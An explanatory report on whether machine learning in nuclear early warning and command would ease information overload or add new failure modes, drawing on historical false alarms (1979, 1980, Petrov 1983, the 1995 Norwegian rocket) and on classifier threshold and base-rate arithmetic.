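# Does AI in nuclear warning and command reduce information overload or add new ways to fail?

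## How nuclear warning works and what the dispute is about

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack and send orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. Over the past decade, officers, officials and analysts have begun to argue about adding machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Supporters, many of them in the military, say that satellites, radars and intelligence agencies deliver more information than their staffs can read, and that software could sort it and give leaders a clearer picture. Others expect the software to introduce its own errors into a system where one serious error could start a nuclear war.

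Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American and Russian systems as large and decades old, linking hundreds of installations to a single decision-maker. It describes China's system as simpler and newer, and those of India and Pakistan as more centralised. The American system is made up of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects the military to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising them between 2025 and 2034.

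The US nuclear warning system was built in layers, and nobody designed it as a whole. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a line of Arctic radars finished in 1957 to spot bombers, radars for ballistic missiles in 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s. The military is now replacing much of this equipment, so whether to use AI has become a practical question.

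American planners hold the system to a standard they call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders a launch, and they must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. These goals conflict, because a force that can fire within minutes under any conditions is harder to lock against misuse. The standard also doesn't rule out a launch based on a false alarm (a warning of an attack that is not happening). If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the order is authentic, the crews obey it and the weapons work, so both parts of the standard are met. The risk of such a launch and the risk of missing a real attack both depend largely on the quality of the warning.

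### From a satellite to an order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, describes the American response to a Russian attack minute by minute. The first sign is the heat of the missile's plume, which infrared satellites detect about one minute after launch, while the engines are still burning. The satellites immediately send the data to warning teams at several command centres. The two most important are NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces.

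The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work of identifying an attack into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. In surveillance, satellites detect and report events. In correlation, staff combine the sensor data with intelligence about anything else that might be hostile. In warning, officers check that the information is valid, using automated displays and speaking directly to the people at the sensor sites. In assessment, commanders judge whether an attack is under way. For North America, that judgement rests partly on the NORAD commander's own view of whether the sensors are right.

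Warning crews go through this routine often. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the NORAD director regularly calling sensor sites and joining a conference with the Pentagon when foreign missiles are launched. Crews therefore have long experience with launches that are not attacks, but none with a nuclear attack.

In Blair's sequence, the teams have until about the fourth minute to report no, medium or high confidence that a missile threatens North America. On medium or high confidence, someone notifies the president and starts dialling advisers into a conference. The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and makes a recommendation. If the president chooses to launch, the Pentagon's war room asks for codes that prove the caller's identity and sends an order about half the length of a tweet. Missile, submarine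 and bomber crews check the order against their own codes.

Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and everyone else advises. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), traces the rule to a 1948 National Security Council decision, which the Pentagon reaffirmed as recently as 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Blair adds that in exercises and real events, some advisers fail to join the call in time, and those who do mostly listen unless the president asks for their views.

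During this sequence, a warning has to be confirmed by two independent sources that work on different physical principles, a practice officers call dual phenomenology. The sources are normally infrared satellites, which detect heat, and ground radars, which bounce radio waves off the missile in flight. Requiring both makes a false alarm less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the satellites and the radars each raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will then be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. This calculation holds only while the causes are unrelated. A fault in the computers where the two data streams meet can corrupt both at once, as happened at NORAD in 1979. Software that fuses data from many sensors would run at that same point.

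Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that an attack is under way. If a neighbouring country launches a research rocket, satellite and radar will both correctly detect a rocket launch.

Public accounts differ on when a second sensor must confirm an attack. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, the president hears of the threat between the fourth and ninth minutes, but ground radars do not detect the missiles until the tenth at the earliest. The Department of Defense does not state a strict rule, saying instead that two sources help to make an assessment credible. The accounts fit together best if radar confirmation raises confidence in a warning that has already reached the president, but much of the detail is secret, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they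 had to piece some of it together. If Blair is right, a president could be hearing about retaliation when only one type of sensor has detected the missiles.

Errors can also occur after the decision. Blair says he personally knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### Three different problems under one name

People who say that nuclear warning suffers from information overload may mean any of three things.

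One form of information overload is having too many objects to track. Space and the upper atmosphere are busy, and warning crews have to tell missiles from everything else that is hot, fast or reflective, and warheads from decoys. This problem arises at the sensor sites and affects the people who watch their displays.

Another kind of overload is having too many reports to read. General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, was referring to this in November 2024 when he spoke of terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor" (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). This overload affects intelligence analysts and planning staffs, who do much of their reading in the weeks before any missile is launched.

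The last problem is too little time. A leader may have only minutes between the first call and the last moment when silo-based missiles could be launched before they are hit. By then the large volume of data has been filtered out, and in Blair's sequence the president receives a level of confidence, a forecast of where the warheads will land and a short list of options. A president at minute twelve is short of information as well as time, and would probably badly want one more independent fact about whether the attack is real.

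Help with one of these does not automatically help with the others. A program that discards false tracks spares the radar crew some work but doesn't reduce the number of reports an intelligence analyst has to read. A program that summarises ten times as many reports does not help the president directly, although it might help indirectly if the summary mentions that a rival had announced a missile test for that morning. In Cotton's own example, which concerned planning, a commander who now needs a couple of hours to work out how to carry out a president's instruction could do so in a couple of minutes. That would help the staff, but the saved time would not necessarily go to deliberation.

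### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI" covers at least three kinds of software in this debate, and they fail in different ways.

The oldest kind consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand. Cortino and Murphy mention SAGE, a 1950s air-defence system that ran on one of the first computer networks. Today's warning system still works largely this way. According to Saltini and colleagues, it automatically generates an alert when processed sensor data crosses a preset threshold, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic path. They list other automated functions already in place: threat assessment that merges the raw feeds, continuous reports on the readiness of forces, displays of options and consequences for commanders, and software that composes the launch message once a person has decided. Engineers can read such a rule, see its threshold and debate changing it, but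 the rule can fail in situations its writers did not foresee.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following such a written rule. Developers show it many examples labelled, say, "missile" or "not a missile", and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. It can pick up combinations of features that no engineer would have thought to specify, which makes it attractive for crowded radar and infrared data. But it depends on its examples, and developers have plenty of recordings of missile tests and none of a large nuclear attack, so they have to fill the gap with simulations.

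Language models are the newest of the three. They learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, so they are better suited to written reports than to radar data. They can summarise and translate documents, answer questions about them, and draft options for a commander. They can also write false statements as fluently as true ones, and a reader in a hurry would have difficulty telling them apart.

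Automation is therefore not new in nuclear warning, and an argument against "AI in NC3" is too broad if it would also rule out the threshold alert. But sixty years of experience with hand-written rules provides little evidence of how a classifier or a language model would behave in the same role.

### The two positions

The dispute is about using AI in everything that comes before a launch order. Almost nobody proposes letting AI give the order, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep that decision.

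STRATCOM and the Air Force have argued most openly for adopting AI. Saltini and colleagues note that STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, its annual written testimony to Congress, was the first with a section on NC3 and AI. In it, Cotton called AI "central" to modernisation, for processing data, sharing it with allies and supporting decisions, with human judgement as the final authority. At an Air Force conference the same year, TWZ reported, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said speed was probably the most critical benefit. He also wanted software to choose the safest route for a message from the president to the forces, arguing that a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised.

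The case for using AI is strongest for the material that analysts currently leave unread. A warning team judges an alert with the help of whatever its analysts have managed to read, and the unread material may include the item that would show a launch to be a test or a sensor to be faulty. Software that went through this material would make false alarms easier to recognise, and declining to use it leaves in place a system that has already produced serious false alarms.

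Neuman said that a human must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data would leave no way of knowing whether the output was sound. This fits awkwardly with the officers' reason for bringing in the software, which was that people cannot keep up with the data. A person can catch the software's mistake only by checking it another way, such as calling the radar site or looking at the raw track. A person who has only the software's summary is approving it largely on trust.

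Arms-control and security analysts argue that the volume of data was never the hard part of nuclear warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, grants that software may be good at detecting launches but argues that it may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. On this view, the worst moments come when a clear signal has an innocent explanation that the sensor data doesn't contain, and a faster, more confident reading of the signal makes those moments worse.

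Agahi also points to conventional war. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This is at most suggestive evidence about nuclear warning, and Palantir, which supplied the targeting software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault. The case does show that an armed force under pressure to move fast can act on bad intelligence even with a human in the loop throughout.

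Many people don't fully hold either position. Agahi supports using AI to filter information, compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and spot malfunctioning sensors, and worries mainly about missing context and excessive reliance. Former officials are similarly torn. In ChinaTalk's March 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, discussed whether better data and decision support lower nuclear risk or only make escalation faster and harder to follow. The disagreement looks easier to resolve one use at a time, because a classifier that flags a failing sensor has little in common with a language model that recommends a response to the president.

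### What the public record shows of adoption

The record is thin, and people read it differently. Two accounts appeared within three days of each other in June 2026. Daniel Boguslaw's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, in The New Republic, described AI in the nuclear system as a reality the country was hurtling toward, ready or not. Scharre and Depp had argued two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) judged that nuclear uses were for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continued in some nuclear areas, such as the cybersecurity of NC3. That summer, Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, still listed the integration of AI among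 the command's modernisation efforts.

Agahi cites machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

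Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that integration of the most advanced AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programme, under which cleared researchers at the weapons laboratories test the companies' models. This is weak evidence about warning centres, because a laboratory can try out a language model on research problems, or test what information it gives about weapons, without making it part of the system that warns the president of an attack.

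A better reason to expect AI in nuclear warning is that most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, and the correlation step uses ordinary intelligence along with sensor data. Even if the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority, as Scharre and Depp report, machine-written analysis can enter a nuclear assessment because the intelligence staff who contribute to it adopted AI tools for other work.

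## What caused past nuclear false alarms

If warning crews have more data than they can handle, past false alarms should show signs of it. The best records cover 1979 and the first half of 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported large Soviet attacks several times. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives the number of times crews had to deal with something that was not an attack.

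Whenever a detection needed a second opinion, the duty officers at the four main US command posts held a conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first six months of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Over the 18 months, that averaged nearly seven routine calls a day and about two calls a week about possible threats. The routine calls all followed either a real physical event or a change in the sensors' settings. The senators called it a continuing problem to keep the infrared satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without overburdening the system with irrelevant detections. The crews did face a kind of overload, from too many objects, but they cleared it daily.

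Only four alerts in those eighteen months reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In two of them, the sensors had detected something real. One was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and the other was a Soviet submarine exercise in which one missile's path looked as if it might end in the United States. The other two, the most alarming, came from the warning system's own computers.

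### Test data on a live screen, 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD falsely showed a mass missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, staff were testing new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. This contradicts the popular version, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

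According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. Some sensors sent them data directly, bypassing NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected none of the launches and the radars had detected none of the 200-odd submarine-launched missiles on the NORAD display. Brown said the officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November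 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and reports that the test data was on the live system for three of them.

Bad data caused the false alarm, and there was very little of it to read. The screen showed one clear but false message, and the officers found the error by checking the same sensors through another route.

Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force installed one for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

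### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC called NORAD, where nobody could see a launch, but the duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. The conference ended after 32 minutes. The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it returned on 6 June, when SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

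NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were open. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the machine that composed the messages randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they stayed correct, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

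Crews at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Procedure prolonged the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but that step automatically triggered other actions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

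After the 3 June false alarm, NORAD's engineers added a program to catch the same error if it recurred. The error came back on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The program did not immediately identify it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

The later fixes were mostly simple. NORAD changed the filler message so it no longer looked like a warning, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. A fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), sent to the Pentagon describes a telephone line that the command centres kept permanently open so that an officer could overrule a false computer display by voice. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had not stopped.

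### Five missiles, 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensors of Oko, a new set of warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty commander at Oko's control centre. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reconstructed the night mainly from his interviews. The console showed one American missile and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, which agreed, and poor weather ruled out a visual check. He thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50, and he reported a false alarm.

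Petrov could confirm his judgment that night only by waiting. He relaxed about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would already have landed, according to a press account in the National Security Archive. Later assessments blamed sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors. The cause was again bad data, and there was not yet a second sensor that could reveal the error. Petrov had too little information, and when he looked for more he found almost none.

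Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, although he is often credited with doing so. Several layers of command stood between him and the Soviet leadership, and Chatham House reports a belief that Soviet forces planned to launch only once under attack, not on a warning alone. The satellite system may also have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, whatever Petrov said.

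### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, off Norway's north-west coast, to study the northern lights. A radar crew at Olenegorsk in north-western Russia detected it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The rocket flew north, reached 1,453 kilometres and passed through the corridor between the American missile silos in North Dakota and Moscow, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch.

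EUCOM's history describes a few minutes of tension. A former CIA official has called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, who say that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake and stood down. The public accounts rest largely on recollections and don't give a minute-by-minute record of what changed the officials' minds. As the radar kept tracking the rocket, its northward course towards Svalbard would have suggested that it wasn't an attack on Russia.

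The radar correctly detected the rocket, but the crew did not know it was a scientific one, which Russia Matters attributes partly to possible lapses in communication. Of the four incidents, this one is closest to the overload that officers now describe, because somebody could in principle have found the missing fact in a document.

### What software would probably have done

Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI given all the early-warning data and asked whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have judged the 1979 alarm, which a training tape caused, to be real. A realistic training tape is meant to supply the same sensor data as a real attack. If it does, no program that sees only those data can tell the drill from an attack. A person would need information from outside the sensor data to recognise the drill, and Lin fears that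 the AI's answer would give leaders false confidence.

The logic is sound, but the premise doesn't quite fit what happened. Brown's memo shows that the simulation reached NORAD's display while the satellites and radars kept reporting normal conditions to SAC and the Pentagon. Whether an AI would have been fooled depends on where it got its data. If it had used only NORAD's merged picture, it would have seen what looked like a real attack. If it had also read each sensor's direct feed, those feeds would have contradicted the merged picture within the first minute. Lin's conclusion therefore holds for the first design, which is tempting because data fusion is meant to replace many feeds with a single picture. It would hold for any design if a future exercise fed simulated data into every sensor line at once.

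The 1980 case better supports Agahi and others who favour using AI to check the sensors. A program that compared the four command posts' displays would have found that they disagreed, and one that compared the displays with the sensor data would have found that the sensors had detected no missiles. Neither program needs machine learning, and engineers could have written both in 1980. SAC later told its duty officer to do what amounted to the second check by hand.

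The check that failed on 6 June was a program written to catch a fault that had appeared three days earlier. A learned fault detector might do better, because it flags any departure from normal traffic and nobody has to describe the fault in advance. But a real attack would also depart from normal traffic. To be useful in a warning centre, the detector would have to distinguish a broken sensor from a working one that is reporting an attack, and for that it would need a second, independent source, much as a person does.

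In 1983 the automated warning system Oko mistook reflected sunlight for a missile and gave that assessment its highest rating. A modern classifier trained on many years of satellite data would probably recognize such reflections, and engineers can calculate when the sun, the clouds and a satellite will line up. But Oko had been in service for only about a year. Recordings from that year might not have included such a reflection, so a classifier trained on them might well have made the same mistake.

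For the Norwegian rocket, the obvious tool would be a database lookup that matches each new radar track against a list of announced launches. It would work only if somebody had entered the launch notice. Software that finds launch notices in incoming messages could help with that step, and of the tools now available, it is the best fit for a past failure.

### Could a machine have had Petrov's doubts?

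Some of Petrov's reasons would be easy for an engineer to write into a program. He had no confirmation from radar, for example, and a program can withhold its highest rating until a second type of sensor agrees. But this rule would delay the warning of a real attack, since ground radars would have picked up the missiles only some minutes later, as Physics Today notes. For the same reason, the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence when Petrov decided.

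The size of an attack is also easy to encode. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Petrov told The Washington Post. All five appeared to come from a single base. Chatham House accepts that programmers could build the number of missiles into a warning algorithm, but doubts that they could foresee every situation. Discounting small attacks also relies on an assumption about how the United States would fight. An opponent who wanted to kill the leadership or blind the radars before the main attack might begin with very few missiles, and the program would discount them.

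Petrov's suspicion of the console is harder to reproduce in software, because a program could hardly identify a false alarm from the same data that had triggered it. He was suspicious partly because the system should not have been able to give its top reliability rating in those conditions. He had also spent several weeks debugging its main computer, and twelve Oko satellites had already failed. A separate monitor with the satellites' fault history might have lowered the rating, if its designers had kept it independent of the first program.

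Petrov also felt that the United States would not attack out of nowhere. In statistical terms, he started from a very low prior probability of attack, and a machine can be given a number for that (the next section covers the arithmetic). But much of the outside information in September 1983 made an attack seem more likely. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were dreadful. The KGB had also been collecting signs of an American first strike since 1981, and many of the reports were inflated or wrong. An AI that combined those reports with the satellite warning could easily have become more confident that the attack was real.

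The argument for using a machine is that Petrov was on duty by chance. He was covering for a sick colleague who, Chatham House suggests, might have questioned the data less. Software would behave the same way on every shift, which is valuable if it is designed well, but any flaw in the design would also be present on every shift.

### The alarms nobody can study

All these alarms ended without a launch, and researchers can study only alarms that ended this way. In the first days after the June 1980 incidents, Brown told Carter that they had weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". About a week later, Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, proposed answers to questions about the incidents, including that there was no chance of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. People had caught every false alarm so far, but that is a poor measure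 of their reliability, because a serious failure might have left nobody to hold an inquiry.

The record has other gaps. NORAD kept no log of false messages caused by its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year. The six-second alarm of 28 May stayed secret for decades. Almost nothing about Petrov's night was public until the 1990s, and there may be Soviet, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani alarms unknown to outsiders. The four incidents are therefore better evidence of how warning systems fail than of how often they fail. None involved a real attack, so they provide no evidence on whether a change that suppressed false alarms would also have suppressed a true one.

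The timing of the known cases was also fortunate. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American incidents, argued that they might have gone worse during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. An overlap with a test was plausible, since the submarine exercise that triggered a threat assessment conference took place on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed. Had the two coincided, an officer checking a false display against the direct feeds would have seen real Soviet launches in the satellite data.

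## Detecting missiles with machine learning

In 1979 and 1980, American crews held phone calls several times a day to sort harmless detections from threatening ones. Defence contractors now offer machine-learning software that would do much of this sorting before anyone makes a call. The software could make a mistaken launch less likely by removing false tracks that might confuse a crew. How much it helps depends on how often it makes errors and whether other sensors make errors at the same time.

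### From a bright spot to a score

America's main warning satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, so a single pixel of their infrared images covers a large area of ground and a missile's plume is only a bright point. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes how a new generation of satellites, which fly much lower, use software to turn such points into tracks. A computer on board first suppresses unwanted heat and light from everything that isn't a target. It then picks out spots that might be missiles and links them across successive images. Each track records the object's position, its motion across the field of view and its brightness. One satellite can't measure how far away the object is, so software on the ground combines tracks from different angles into a three-dimensional path.

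A radar tracks an object by timing its echo to get the distance and following the change in distance to get the speed. The echo's strength gives a rough idea of the object's size and shape.

A classifier takes a track as a list of numbers, such as speed, altitude, shape, and brightness each second. Harmless sources usually produce different numbers from missiles. The Defense Support Program satellites, which the Space Force retired in September 2026, could detect forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). A fire stays in roughly the same place and burns for hours. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can be very bright but doesn't climb. A rocket climbs and speeds up, its brightness changes when it drops a stage, and it goes dark within minutes when its fuel runs out.

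The classifier gives each new track a score, say between 0 and 1. A high score means that the track resembles the missiles in the training data. During training, the classifier learns how much weight to give each measurement and each combination of them. For example, a moderately bright spot might get a high score only if it is also climbing at a certain rate.

Researchers also apply machine learning one step earlier, to single images. They have worked on finding tiny infrared targets for about 30 years, and deep learning has brought rapid progress, according to the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). The method in *Point Source Target Detection and Localization in Single Frame Infrared Imagery* (2024) consistently finds more than 80% of point-like targets with few false alarms. A detector that misses a missile in one image may still find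 it in a later one, because a missile burns for minutes and a satellite takes many images of it. If the misses in successive images were unrelated, the detector would miss the same missile three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But the misses are often related, because a cloud that hides a missile in one image will probably hide it in the next.

### Where to set the threshold

The software reports a missile when an event's score reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of real missiles reported, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events reported as missiles. In an invented example, software with a threshold of 0.5 might detect 99 missiles in 100 and wrongly report one harmless event in 1,000. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might cut the wrong reports to one in 10,000 but detect only 90 missiles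 in 100. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so developers need a better classifier or better data to reduce both.

The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error would be, which varies between countries. If American satellites miss an attack, radars may still detect it some minutes later, and submarines at sea could retaliate even if nothing detected it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) also cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. A country that fears losing its whole force in a first strike has more reason to set the threshold low and accept false alarms.

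China may worry more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, by Richter and Tom, who are students at Berkeley, cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The people who wrote them were mainly concerned with false negatives, unlike American military analysts. Richter and Tom worked from published Chinese sources, which show what researchers in China study but not what threshold the military uses.

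A warning centre can also use several thresholds. Software might record every track above a low score, show an operator those above a second, higher score, and call for a conference only above a third. The lowest threshold can let through many errors because each takes an operator only a few seconds.

### Northrop Grumman's filter

One of the few performance figures that a contractor has made public comes from this lowest level. Northrop Grumman developed a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space Force's current warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). According to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, there were about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch, and the company's algorithms removed 80% of the false tracks from the high-orbit SBIRS satellites. At that rate, about 240 would remain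 for each launch. These must be mostly tracks that crews dismiss at their consoles, since only a tiny number of alarms ever reach senior officers.

The 80% figure means little without the number of real missiles that the software wrongly rejected. A program that discarded 80% of tracks at random would also cut false tracks by 80%, but it would lose 80% of the real missiles too. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge of the work, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the software is meant to ensure no real missile is sorted wrongly, but outsiders can't check whether it does without a measured detection rate.

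Stengel also said that the software would mark the tracks it scored as doubtful, not delete them, and show them to an operator, who would decide. The marking saves operators work only if they check those tracks less carefully, but then it no longer protects against a missed missile. Northrop could publish how long operators spend on a marked track and how often they overrule the mark without revealing much about the sensors.

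The company planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and the Space Force was due to start using it at the SBIRS ground stations that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that this happened.

### Ground systems and new satellites

FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's replacement for the ground system that processes its warning data, has also reached operational crews. Space Operations Command, which ran the Space Force's warning squadrons, announced that a squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted a second version on 23 September 2025. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote the data-processing software, says the software uses AI and machine learning at every stage of processing. It says this makes the system much more sensitive, so that crews can detect more and stealthier threats sooner. The company published no error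 rates with its announcement.

Stengel attributed the false tracks to sensors becoming more sensitive, saying that more sensitive sensors produce more of them. Machine learning therefore has two conflicting uses in missile warning. SciTec uses it to find fainter objects, which tends to add false tracks, while Northrop offers it to remove them.

FORGE first went to a centre that supports regional operations, according to Sodders's Space Force article *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. By early 2027 it should also support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock watch that the service calls its "no-fail" mission. If that schedule holds, machine learning will soon process data for the squadron whose mistakes matter most.

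Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who helps run FORGE, told Sodders that the older ground system was not built for the amount of data now coming. Much of the expected growth in data will come from a new low-orbit constellation that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building. The constellation is to have at least 300 to 500 satellites and cost nearly $35 billion through 2029. According to GAO, the agency must replace each satellite about every five years.

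GAO counts 616 satellites in the first three operational batches, but most of them will relay data. The contracts for those batches cover only about 158 satellites that carry missile sensors. That would still be a large increase on SBIRS, which has ten sets of sensors, but most of this increase has yet to arrive. The Space Development Agency had 84 satellites of the first operational batch in orbit by October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX launches 21 SDA Tranche 1 data relay satellites* (2026) reports that all of them relay data.

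Low orbit should make dim, manoeuvring weapons easier to follow, but the satellites move quickly over the ground, so the background in their images keeps changing and clutter is harder to remove. Pentagon officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain aspect of the Tracking Layer, the part of the constellation that carries the missile sensors. On the demonstration satellites, operators had to tell the sensors when to record, in ten-minute windows, and the data sometimes took days to reach the ground. With the first operational batch, the agency will try for the first time to detect a launch without such a prompt.

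### Why most alarms would still be false

A classifier can have low error rates and still be wrong almost every time it reports an attack, because attacks are so rare. The figures in the example below are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the sensors record 10,000 harmless events a year, and the classifier mistakes one in every 10,000 for an attack. It would then raise one false alarm a year on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the classifier would detect it 99% of the time. In a thousand years, it would raise about one real alarm and a thousand false ones on average, so only about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

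To reduce false alarms, developers could build a classifier with a tenth of the false positives, or the warning centre could keep the old classifier and require a radar to confirm each alarm. If a fairly crude radar wrongly confirmed 1% of false alarms, the second option would leave a tenth as many as the first.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1 | about 0.1% |
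| Classifier with a tenth of the false positives | 0.1 | about 1% |
| Original classifier and an independent radar | 0.01 | about 9% |
| Original classifier and a radar that repeats half of its errors | about 0.5 | about 0.2% |

The crude radar helps far more than the better classifier, provided its errors are independent of the classifier's. If the radar also errs on half of the classifier's false alarms, nearly all the benefit disappears. It wrongly confirms that half plus 1% of the rest, so a false alarm gets through about every two years instead of once a century. Even if the radar repeated only one in a hundred of the classifier's errors, on top of its independent ones, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 9% to about 5%.

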